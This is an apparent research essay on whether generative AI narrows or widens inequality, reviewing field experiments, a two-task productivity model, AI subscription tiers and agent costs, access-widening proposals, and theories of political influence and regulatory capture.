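In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers gave some of the entrepreneurs a business adviser based on GPT-4, but could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit. In the first version of the paper, they reported that entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the experiment gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. In a later version, they put the loss at nearly 10% and wrote more cautiously that high performers "may have benefited" by over 15%.

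Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and carried out. For example, a chatbot might suggest that a shop owner cut prices, advertise more and add a new line of goods. An owner who can't tell which suits her shop may well pick the one that loses money. AI left people who were already behind with less than they would have had without it, which is worse for equality than if they had gained a little.

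Roldán-Monés found that stronger participants in a university debating competition gained more from AI. Debating is closer to political argument than any of the other tasks in these experiments, so more studies like this one would be useful.

#### Experienced programmers

The largest study to find a widening gap is observational. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and store code. The data run from 2019 to the end of 2024, when AI wrote about 29% of the functions that American developers contributed in the programming language Python.

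The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the same American developers at different times, as their use of AI changed. A rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more contributions per quarter. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers saw no statistically significant effect. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Early-career developers nonetheless used AI more, for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

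This is hard to reconcile with the three experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which less experienced developers gained more. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and find the mistakes in it. They also measured output by the number of contributions, which might miss some benefits to beginners, such as finishing the same project with half the effort. Because they did not assign AI use at random, something else, such as a developer's job, may have changed at the same time. The experiments are stronger evidence about cause, but the GitHub data cover far more people over a longer time, doing work they chose themselves.

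### Skill and experience in using AI

People could also differ in how well they use AI, whatever their education. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them in engineering. The students studied how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. On the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the others 48%.

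Anand and Idan found that "AI interaction competence", the ability to write good prompts and to filter, check and refine the answers, predicted how much students gained from ChatGPT. Grades and prior knowledge did not, so AI had neither a levelling nor a widening effect on the usual measures of academic ability in this study. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than others if they were good at handling AI, but much less if they weren't.

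I would not put much weight on the exact result. Anand and Idan first say that students rated their own competence in a survey, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour. The exam was about language models, and students who are good at using them may find the subject easier to study for other reasons. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 dropped out of the group with it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

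If the finding holds, its effect on inequality depends on who has the skill. The chat logs from Argentina suggest that education helps a little. It also seems possible to make up for a lack of skill. Anand and Idan gave some beginners in the ChatGPT group a list of essential topics and the order in which to study them. Those beginners scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners without the list, and their scores varied less. The list helped most where competence was low. These differences were only weakly significant, but an extra hour of study a day made no difference.

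#### Whether people learn by using AI

If people get better at using AI through practice, early users have a head start, and they tend to be richer and better educated. Anthropic looked for this effect in conversations with Claude from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, a relative difference of about 10%. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after also adjusting for factors such as the model and country.

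Longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more, handed over whole tasks less often, and were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work.

This suggests that people learn by experience, but falls well short of showing it. Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got little out of Claude have probably stopped using it, so they are missing from the long-standing users. A better test would follow the same people from their first week onwards. Even if the whole difference comes from learning, 3 to 5 points is a modest advantage, and later starters could catch up with practice.

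### Why the results differ

The levelling and widening studies differ partly in the type of task they used. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and rated tasks on how much knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is, and how much the parts depend on each other. They found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so most studies find a levelling effect partly because of the tasks researchers chose.

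On a well-defined task, a weak performer can often copy a good answer without understanding it. In Argentina, 64% of assistant users submitted an answer that included a full copy of the assistant's text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and warn that some of the reported gains for novices may come from it. On an open-ended problem like running a shop, the user has to judge which of several plausible suggestions is right, which takes much of the skill that weak performers lack.

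Political work includes both types of task. Writing a clear comment in favour of a position the group has already chosen resembles the task in Argentina. Deciding which clause of a 90-page rule is worth fighting over, or whether to accept a compromise, is more like running a business. AI may well make comment letters more equal in quality while widening differences in strategy.

Some of the remaining differences in results come from who took part. The "low performers" were elite consultants in one study and struggling shopkeepers in another. Benefiting from AI may require a minimum of knowledge that every consultant has and some shopkeepers lack. A sample can also lack the gap that AI is supposed to narrow. Cruces and colleagues mention a representative British sample, studied by Haslberger and colleagues, in which people with more education did no better on the tasks even without AI.

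Lichtinger objects more broadly that these experiments give everyone the same task, while people in real jobs do different tasks. AI can help weak analysts catch up with strong ones and still help analysts far more than cleaners. He and Hosseini find suggestive evidence that predicted gains are larger in occupations that require more expertise. Experiments that give workers a tool also can't detect AI replacing people instead of helping them.

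### A model with two tasks

Benzell and Myers have a simple model in which the same technology can first narrow a gap and later widen it. A worker's job consists of two tasks, and AI can do one of them. Call them drafting and judgement, with AI able to do the drafting. In the simplest version of the model:

output = √(drafting skill × judgement skill)

Workers use AI for drafting only if it drafts better than they do. In that case, the AI's ability replaces their drafting skill in the formula.

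Suppose a weak worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and a strong worker has a skill of 9 at both. Without AI they produce 4 and 9. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at drafting.

| AI's drafting ability | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
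| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first only the weak worker uses AI, so the difference between the two workers shrinks. Once AI drafts better than the strong worker, both use it, and better drafting is worth more to the worker with better judgement. The difference then grows, and it becomes larger than it was without AI when AI's ability passes 25.

The ratio, by contrast, falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there, so by this measure AI never makes the workers less equal than they were. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output, as most experiments do. If groups compete for the attention of the same officials, the ratio may be the better measure. It can rise again in versions of the model where good drafting does less to make up for poor judgement, but in this example it would never exceed its original 2.25.

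The result also depends on whether people who are good at one task are good at the other. Suppose the strong worker drafts badly (4) but has excellent judgement (25), and the weak worker drafts well (9) but has poor judgement (4). They produce 10 and 6. An AI with a drafting ability of 9 raises the strong worker's output to 15 and leaves the weak worker's at 6, so the difference grows from 4 to 9.

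People who are good at one cognitive skill are usually good at others. Among 1,618 American workers, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. They argue that this explains the early experiments, because the AI of the time was better than the weakest workers at many tasks but not better than the strongest. The pattern may be different within a single firm, because employers tend to hire people of similar overall ability. A colleague who writes badly was probably hired for some other strength.

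The model does not easily explain the Kenyan result, because nobody in it can lose from having AI. It assumes that workers always know whether AI is better than they are, and Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this assumption matters. The struggling entrepreneurs presumably did not know which advice was good. To account for them, the model would need to include people who misjudge AI more often when they are weak at the task.

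Levelling effects may therefore not last. In the 2026 version of their paper, Benzell and Myers write that in many of the cases they study, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves. Cruces and colleagues still found a large levelling effect with an AI model from April 2025, much newer than those in the early experiments, so the reversal had not yet happened for that task. They also warn that the effect could weaken or reverse with more capable AI. In Benzell and Myers's model, the gap would disappear if AI became better than everyone at every part of a job, provided that everyone had the same AI.

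### Combining use and gain

The results from Argentina make it possible to work out roughly how much the less educated would have to use AI for the gap to narrow:

new gap = old gap + (uptake of the more educated × their gain) − (uptake of the less educated × their gain)

In the US Census Bureau's household figures from June 2025, 75% of people with a bachelor's degree and 33% of people who hadn't finished high school reported using AI. At those rates, the gap would grow from 0.548 to 0.548 + (0.75 × 0.834) − (0.33 × 1.242), or about 0.76. AI would have widened the gap by more than a third, even though each less educated user gained about 1.5 times as much as each more educated one.

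The gap narrows only if the less educated use AI at more than 67% of the rate of the more educated (0.834 divided by 1.242). If 75% of the more educated use AI, a little over 50% of the less educated would have to use it.

This example combines gains from Argentina with uptake from the United States. The less educated groups also differ, since the participants in Argentina had all finished high school, unlike the Americans in the comparison. The table repeats the calculation with other figures.

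| Source of the uptake figures | More educated | Less educated | Less educated as a share of more educated | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US households, June 2025 | 75% | 33% | 44% | 0.76 |
| US workers who use AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, March 2026 | 46% | 16% | 35% | 0.73 |
| EU residents with high and medium education, 2025 | 49% | 26% | 53% | 0.63 |
| Participants in Argentina who had used AI before | 77% | 68% | 88% | 0.35 |
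| Everyone uses AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

The gap narrows to about 0.35 among the Argentine participants, who are the closest match because the gains and the uptake come from the same people. But these figures count anyone who had ever used AI, and people who join online survey panels and own a computer probably use it more than their neighbours. The gap grows when uptake is taken from the American workers, who better match the type of task, or from the EU figures, which better match the level of education.

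The 67% threshold is also uncertain. Because of sampling error in the two gains, it could be anywhere from about 50% to 83%. Both American comparisons fall below that range and the Argentine one falls above it, so the direction of those results is fairly robust. The EU comparison falls inside the range, so its direction is uncertain.

The gains in the formula are also averages over everyone who was offered the assistant, including the 19% of less educated and 14% of more educated people who didn't use it. Some people in the group without AI apparently used it anyway. Adjusting for both gives gains of about 1.77 standard deviations for less educated users and 1.17 for more educated users. The gap for American households then grows to 0.84 instead of 0.76, and the gap in Argentina shrinks to 0.25 instead of 0.35. The threshold barely changes.

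A harder problem is that the formula assumes non-users would gain as much as users if they started. People who already use AI have probably found a use for it, while a hotel cleaner may have tried it and found none. If so, raising uptake among the less educated would narrow the gap by less than the formula implies.

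## How paid tiers and AI agents let money buy capability

Outside experiments, people use the AI they can pay for, and expensive plans offer stronger models and more work from AI agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title phrase as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or agents of unequal quality and number.

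### Availability, quality and quantity

Availability means whether someone can use an agent at all. This depends on whether one is offered where they live, whether they can afford it and whether they know how to use it. Access to a chatbot isn't enough, because an agent also needs software that lets the model plan, open other programs and keep working on its own. For example, the tenants' organiser in the invented case can chat with Claude on its free plan, but she can't give it a task to finish in the background.

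Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition (for instance, how aggressive or polite it is). Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality. An agent with no access to a legal database or a filing system can only give advice, however intelligent it is. Good reasoning may also become cheap while the owner of the legal database still charges a lot to connect an agent to it.

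Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. Several weak agents can outperform one strong agent, especially if they use different models or tools, because nearly identical agents mostly repeat each other.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier digital tools because people can delegate to them at scale and because agents compete with each other directly. A word processor helps a lawyer write faster, but her working hours still limit how many letters she can write. With agents, she is limited more by her budget. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce, and think it "far from clear" that the levelling effects of chatbots would survive the shift to agents.

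The developer in the invented case already delegates work to a policy staff and outside lawyers. The tenants have nobody to delegate to, so their first agent may be worth more to them than another thousand agents are to the developer. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants and personal assistants. Whether this happens depends on what cheap agents can do compared with expensive ones.

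### What each plan includes

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most detailed public price lists, charge individuals similar amounts. The ordinary paid plan costs $20 a month at both, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and Anthropic. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists premium plans at $100, $200 and $500. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Claude Max at $100, and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) lists Claude Ultra at $200. The limits below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, OpenAI's guide to usage and Anthropic's comparison of plans.

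| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Free | One model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlimited ordinary text, with separate limits on files, data analysis and images | The smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet. No research mode or coding agent |
| $20 | GPT-6 Astra, about 5 to 45 messages every five hours | Opus, a stronger model. Fable, the strongest, costs extra |
| $100 | No five-hour limit | 5 times the usage of the $20 plan, up to half of it on Fable |
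| $200 | More usage than the $100 plan | 10 times the weekly usage of the $20 plan, up to half of it on Fable |
| $500 | The most usage, and the fastest mode | No such plan |

The ChatGPT message limits apply to Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and programming. They cover use of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026 and has since been followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also offers a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which cost $8 a month in the United States when it launched worldwide.

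Few households pay for AI, so for most people the difference in quality between free and paid plans probably matters more than the differences in quantity between paid plans. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Luna for focused or repetitive tasks, such as sorting items or making short edits, and GPT-6 Astra for research, analysis and complex problems.

Published scores give a rough idea of this difference but presumably understate it, because they compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than the free Luna. APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, reports that Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks on a computer's command line. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, Astra scored 97.6% and Sol 83.0%. Having a weaker model think for longer may not make up for the difference, since OpenAI notes that Astra at low effort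 can outperform Sol at high effort.

Above $20, paying more mostly buys more usage. Claude Max costs five times as much as Pro for five times the usage, and Ultra costs ten times as much for ten times the weekly usage, so heavy users get no volume discount. Their plans do include Fable, whereas Pro subscribers pay for it by the token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes). Companies can buy much more usage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* describes business plans that charge for Fable by the token and have no weekly limit.

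Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic charges developers twice the normal price for a mode that runs its top models up to 2.5 times faster. Among OpenAI's personal plans, only the $500 one includes the fastest mode, which uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate.

About 24% of US adults live in households that earn under $50,000. In Epoch AI's survey, they made up only about 6% of Claude's weekly users and 17% of ChatGPT's, but 32% of Meta AI's.

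### What a budget buys on a 300-page rule

Suppose the state office's draft rule is 300 pages long and each party has one month to study it with AI agents. At 500 words a page, the rule has about 150,000 words, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

GPT-6 Astra costs developers $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the same as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Reading the rule once and writing a short memo would therefore cost about $2. An agent that studies the rule properly needs many steps, such as tracing a definition through every clause that uses it, and the model processes the whole text again at each step. Providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. APIYI gives prices of $12.50 per million tokens for storing new text and $1 for rereading it.

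Say a thorough review takes 40 steps and the agent writes 2,000 tokens at each.

| Part of the review | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the rule and the agent's own notes | 278,000 | $12.50 | $3.48 |
| Rereading them at each step | 9,282,000 | $1 | $9.28 |
| Writing | 80,000 | $50 | $4.00 |
| Total | | | $16.76 |

With the discount on rereading, $20 buys one review, $200 buys about 12 and $20,000 buys about 1,200. A user who doesn't know how to get the discount would pay about $100 per review, so skill also affects how many reviews a budget buys.

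The value of the extra reviews depends on how hard the problems in the rule are to find. If one review finds a given problem with probability p, and reviews are independent, then n reviews find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares an obvious problem with an obscure one, such as a loophole created by two definitions 200 pages apart. Each review has a 30% chance of finding the obvious problem and a 1% chance of finding the obscure one.

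| Monthly budget | Reviews | Finds the obvious problem | Finds the obscure problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| $200 | 12 | 99% | 11% |
| $20,000 | 1,200 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Spending $200 is almost as good as spending $20,000 for finding obvious problems. The larger budget mainly helps find obscure ones, which may well matter most to a company's lawyers. The table probably exaggerates this advantage, because reviews by the same model tend to miss the same problems. The developer could reduce this overlap by using several models and giving each agent a different job, such as comparing the rule with other states' laws or looking for grounds to sue.

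Someone also has to check the results and use them. If each review produces a ten-page memo, $20,000 buys 1,200 memos, or 12,000 pages, and some will describe problems that don't exist. A company with a policy staff can have agents sort the memos and lawyers check the best ones, while the tenants' two part-time organisers might struggle to check 12 memos.

Subscriptions are often a better deal than paying by the token, at least for small budgets. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT Plus allows at least five Astra messages every five hours. Someone who uses one such allowance each working day would get about 100 messages a month, unless they reach the weekly limit first. Each message can start a long task, so $20 could cover several reviews, and the largest budget probably buys less than 1,000 times as much as the smallest. An organiser who pays $20 for the right plan can use the same model as the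 company, but much less often.

### Contests between agents

Some uses of AI help a person regardless of which AI other people use. If a chatbot explains a lease correctly, the tenant can understand it no matter which AI the landlord uses. But in a negotiation, the outcome depends as much on the other side's agent as on one's own.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that a tenant and a landlord dispute a deposit of $1,000, and that each gets a share in proportion to their strength in the dispute:

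tenant's share = tenant's strength / (tenant's strength + landlord's strength)

Without AI, the tenant has a strength of 1 and the landlord 3, so the tenant gets $250. If AI doubles the strength of both, the tenant still gets $250. If a free agent doubles the tenant's strength and an expensive one quadruples the landlord's, the tenant gets 2/14 of the deposit, or about $143, which is less than without AI even though the tenant argues better. If the tenant's strength quadruples and the landlord's only doubles, the tenant gets $400.

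The dispute over the draft rule is partly a contest of this kind, because the office can adopt only one definition of "serious incident". But a comment can also point out a mistake that everyone wants fixed.

There is less evidence on contests between agents than on people working with chatbots. Sharp and colleagues warn that the side with the weaker agent could get a worse deal, citing work by Zhu and co-authors (2025) on agents that negotiate in consumer markets. But they also describe automated negotiation as largely unmeasured, and suggest controlled contests between agents from different price tiers as one way to measure it. The size of the advantage is hard to guess from ordinary benchmarks. An aggressive agent may negotiate well even if it is worse at mathematics, and two strong agents might find a deal that suits both sides.

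A powerful party can also refuse to deal with the other side's agent. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites block agents with technical barriers and terms of service, often without telling users. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from the website as well as from its user. That standard would let a company that screens tenants shut out agents that help people contest a rejection, while running as many agents of its own as it liked.

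Pattison and colleagues propose that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, that agents should identify themselves, and that websites should restrict them only to prevent concrete harm. This would cost the public little, apart from enforcement. The main objection is that websites have good reasons, such as preventing fraud and server overload, to keep out much automated traffic, and a user's honest agent can be hard to tell from a malicious bot.

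### Whether falling prices will close the gap

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, became 280 times cheaper in less than two years, according to Gannatti's *280x Cheaper* (2025). Free plans have improved too. In August 2026, OpenAI made text chats unlimited for free users, but only with the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

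Such price cuts could close most of the gap on tasks with a ceiling. If reviews of the draft rule became 280 times cheaper, $20 would buy more than 330 of them, and the chance of finding the obscure problem would rise from 1% to about 96%. The developer would gain little, because it was already almost certain to find the problem.

Contests have no such ceiling. If prices fall equally for everyone, a budget 1,000 times larger still buys 1,000 times as much. The gap would narrow only if extra agents stopped being useful, or if richer parties chose not to spend what they saved. Demand for top models gives little sign that richer parties are holding back. Frazier (2026) writes in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that the largest companies are willing to spend millions of dollars on tokens even as AI tool providers raise prices. He also cites a Microsoft estimate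 that 80% of the Fortune 500 use AI agents, though it doesn't measure how much they use them.

The best models have also stayed expensive. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, puts the median price at $2 per million tokens read, and Astra costs five times that. In July 2026, Anthropic removed Fable 5 from its $20 plan after a promotion ended. Subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by the token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Wheeler warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that lower prices won't be enough to close the gap.

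However, prices per token can be misleading. According to APIYI, OpenAI claims that Astra needs roughly 70% fewer tokens than Sol for equivalent tasks. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token, so the same task would cost about 25% less with Astra (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75). People who can buy tokens might therefore get higher quality for less money, an option that people on free plans don't have.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't control who uses it. Sharp and colleagues point out that access then depends on computing power, engineering and expertise, and richer users have more of all three. A tenants' group is unlikely to run a large model on its own computers. It could still benefit if many companies host the same open model and compete on price, or if a university runs one for local groups.

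A rule can also outlast the gap in AI access that shaped it. If prices fall 280-fold in two years, they fall by only about 40% during a 60-day comment period. The tenants might be able to afford a thousand reviews by the time the rule is five years old, but the comment period will have closed years earlier.

### Proposals to widen access

#### A publicly funded minimum of tokens

Frazier wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allotment of tokens. A federal AI Access Fund would pay for it, the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases, and people could spend their tokens with any certified provider. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of large AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband access.

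Frazier doesn't set the size of the allotment or estimate its cost. At $20 a month for each of about 270 million adults, it would cost roughly $65 billion a year before any bulk discount. If only half of them claimed it, about the share that uses chatbots, it would cost around $32 billion.

His main example is Maria, an invented restaurant owner whose landlord, insurer and competitor all use AI against her, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. ChatGPT now offers unlimited free text, so that limit is out of date there, but Maria would still lack a strong model and an agent. Legal help is a plausible use of the tokens. Frazier cites a finding by the law professor Julian Nyarko that other law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. However, the finding covers only answers to legal questions, and winning a case also takes evidence and someone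 to present it.

The token allotment would mostly help people who already use AI and want more from it. Many non-users aren't interested, and the others would still need to learn what to do with the tokens. Taking the money from broadband support could even hurt the households that most need help getting online.

A minimum also doesn't limit what the biggest spenders can buy. In the invented case, $20 of tokens would let each tenant buy about one review, compared with the developer's 1,200. If people could pool their tokens, a tenants' group with 1,000 members could match a $20,000 budget for a month. Frazier doesn't propose pooling, and Congress would have to prevent employers or companies from collecting other people's allotments.

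Frazier prefers his plan to two ideas from AI executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested giving every citizen a share of the computing power behind a future model. Frazier thinks this would leave too much control with one company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has proposed an auction to spread the benefits of advanced AI. Frazier rejects this idea because an auction doesn't guarantee anyone anything.

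#### Universal basic agency

Sharp and colleagues discuss a broader idea called universal basic agency. It is based on seeing access to agents as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful to them, and people could still buy better agents or more of them. A token allotment could meet part of this standard, but people who need training or a simpler interface to use an agent would be entitled to those too. Universal basic agency would therefore cost more than Frazier's plan for the same amount of AI use.

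Guaranteeing everyone a good enough agent would probably do more for people with little education, since it covers skill as well as price. But it is hard to decide what counts as good enough. An agent that can handle a landlord's form letters today may be useless once the landlord has a better agent, so where agents compete, the minimum would have to rise with everyone else's spending. Societies also accept that some people have better lawyers than others, and it is unclear why agents should meet a stricter standard. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents' autonomy and the ease of multiplying them might be a reason, but leave the question open.

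#### A public AI service

A government could instead run its own agent, much as it runs libraries. Renting a frontier model at list prices would cost about as much per user as Frazier's plan. An open-weight model would avoid the rental fees but require computers and engineers. The agent could fill in forms and find benefits that people are entitled to, which would help poorer people most because these tasks burden them most. Sharp and colleagues point to Taiwan's digital public infrastructure as a precedent, but note that governments have a mixed record of building digital services.

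People who used a government's agent to criticise that government's AI rules might reasonably wonder who could read their drafts. Relying on one supplier could also lock the state into the technology of a company it is supposed to regulate.

#### Subsidising private plans

Paying for existing subscriptions would be the quickest option. A $20-a-month plan for every adult in a household earning under $50,000, about 65 million people, would cost up to $16 billion a year and give them much better models than the free ones. But a large share of the money would go to the companies the public is trying to oversee, and those companies could raise prices or cut what the plan includes. A subsidy would not have prevented Pro subscribers from losing Fable in July 2026.

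If the aim is to balance influence over AI rules, subsidising organisations would be far cheaper than subsidising individuals. Giving 1,000 civic groups $20,000 a month each would cost $240 million a year, less than 2% of the cost of the household subsidy. Anthropic already offers eligible nonprofits discounts on its plans for organisations. But somebody would have to choose which groups to subsidise, and officials might favour those that agree with them. A group that depends on discounts from an AI company may also hesitate to call for stricter rules on that company.

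## How skills and money become political influence

A better AI plan gives a group more say over AI rules only if it adds to something that political influence depends on. It can do this by a fast route or a slow one. On the fast route, AI directly improves political work. For example, the developer in the invented case uses agents to find a loophole in the draft rule before comments close. On the slow route, AI raises some groups' income and wealth over several years, and they spend part of it on politics. The main theories of political influence predate chatbots and disagree about what matters most.

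### Time, money and civic skills

Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, asked why people of higher socioeconomic status take part in politics more. They pointed to time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. People acquire civic skills early in life and later at work, in organisations, and in churches and synagogues. A manager who runs meetings and writes reports practises much of what a political campaign requires, while a hotel cleaner may have little chance to. Brady and colleagues found that these three resources had powerful effects on political activity, which explains why status predicts it so well. Voting, donating and giving time each require a different mix of resources, so participation is more unequal in some of these activities than in others.

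People may not spend the time AI saves them at work on politics, so AI probably helps more by speeding up political work itself. Reading the 300-page draft rule takes about ten hours at 250 words a minute. If a chatbot cuts this to two hours of summaries and questions, each of the tenants' part-time organisers saves eight hours, perhaps half their working week. The developer's staff save as much time per person, but they would have read the rule anyway, while the organisers might not have.

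Money is distributed much more unequally than time. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a July 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the top tenth of US households held 59% of the country's wealth and the bottom half held less than 3%. The average household in the top tenth therefore had roughly 100 times as much wealth as the average household in the bottom half. AI lowers the cost of some things that political money buys, such as translation, legal research and first drafts, which most helps groups that could not afford them before. But it can't replace a campaign donation, so unequal giving would remain even if everyone had the same AI.

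AI could reduce inequality most in civic skills, at least in writing, as it did in the Argentine experiment. It would probably help less at hearings and meetings, where people have to answer on the spot. But fewer people will learn these skills at work if AI writes the reports that junior staff used to write, or if companies hire fewer junior staff. Barr sees some evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs, but little evidence of job losses across the economy.

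The internet is a discouraging precedent. Schlozman, Verba and Brady report that the evidence does not support the hope that the internet and social media will make citizens' voices more equal. The internet made it easier to send a letter to an official, but people still had to know what to write. AI differs in an important way, because a chatbot can also help people work out what to write.

### Why small groups organise more easily

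The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small stakes. If a campaign wins a better rule, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to let the others do the work.

Suppose a strict reporting rule would cost the developer $10 million and save a million tenants $20 each, or $20 million in total. Either side can run a campaign for $50,000, which raises its chance of getting the outcome it wants by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $1 million to the developer, so the developer will pay for it. It is worth $2 million to the tenants together, but only $2 to each. They could split the cost at five cents each, but each tenant gets the same benefit without paying, and a single five-cent contribution makes practically no difference.

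Now suppose AI makes campaigns 100 times cheaper, so that one costs $500. The developer can run more of them. An ordinary tenant still won't spend $500 to gain $2, and the price would have to fall 25,000-fold from the original $50,000 before she would. But another tenant might have lost $20,000 because the screening software wrongly rejected her, and could recover it if the strict rule passed. The campaign is worth $2,000 to her, so she would pay $500 for it but not $50,000. Cheap AI labour can therefore get a large group represented if at least one member has a lot at stake.

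An existing organisation can do the same job. The tenants' group, for example, already has two organisers who would use the savings. Olson thought that large groups otherwise depend on compulsion or on special benefits for members, such as free legal advice. AI could make these benefits cheaper to provide but also less attractive, because people who get decent legal or tax advice from a chatbot have less reason to join a tenants' group or an accountants' association.

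Cheap AI labour seems likely to help large groups that already have an organisation or a few very committed members, and to do little for people with neither. As with falling prices, whether it narrows the gap with the developer depends on whether extra work eventually stops being useful to the developer. Olson's argument assumes that people act out of self-interest, but many support causes that bring them no personal gain. The argument therefore explains why large groups are at a disadvantage better than it predicts which of them will fail to organise.

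### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The idea is most closely associated with the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers. Voters leave decisions to representatives with wide discretion because voting on every issue would take too much time.

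Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures that weaken substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. He thought industries often prefer barriers over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

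He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Limits were looser in states with more trucks on farms, better roads and longer average rail journeys, on which trucks competed less with trains. These three factors explained about half of the variation in states' limits for four-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that economic interests shaped the rules, but weaker evidence that industries control their own regulators, because the railroads were using the law against a rival and farmers pushed the other way.

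ProMarket also published a critique that calls Stigler's most famous line overstated. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and for political limits on what an industry gets. One limit is that small firms have more influence than their market share suggests. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

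A milder version of the theory may fit AI better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real safety benefits can still protect large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies can afford it more easily than small innovators can. The costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove many small banks out of business. In the invented case, safety tests that cost $5 million a year would take 0.05% of a developer's $10 billion revenue, but 25% of a start-up's $20 million revenue. The developer might therefore support strict testing, as long as it also applied to start-ups.

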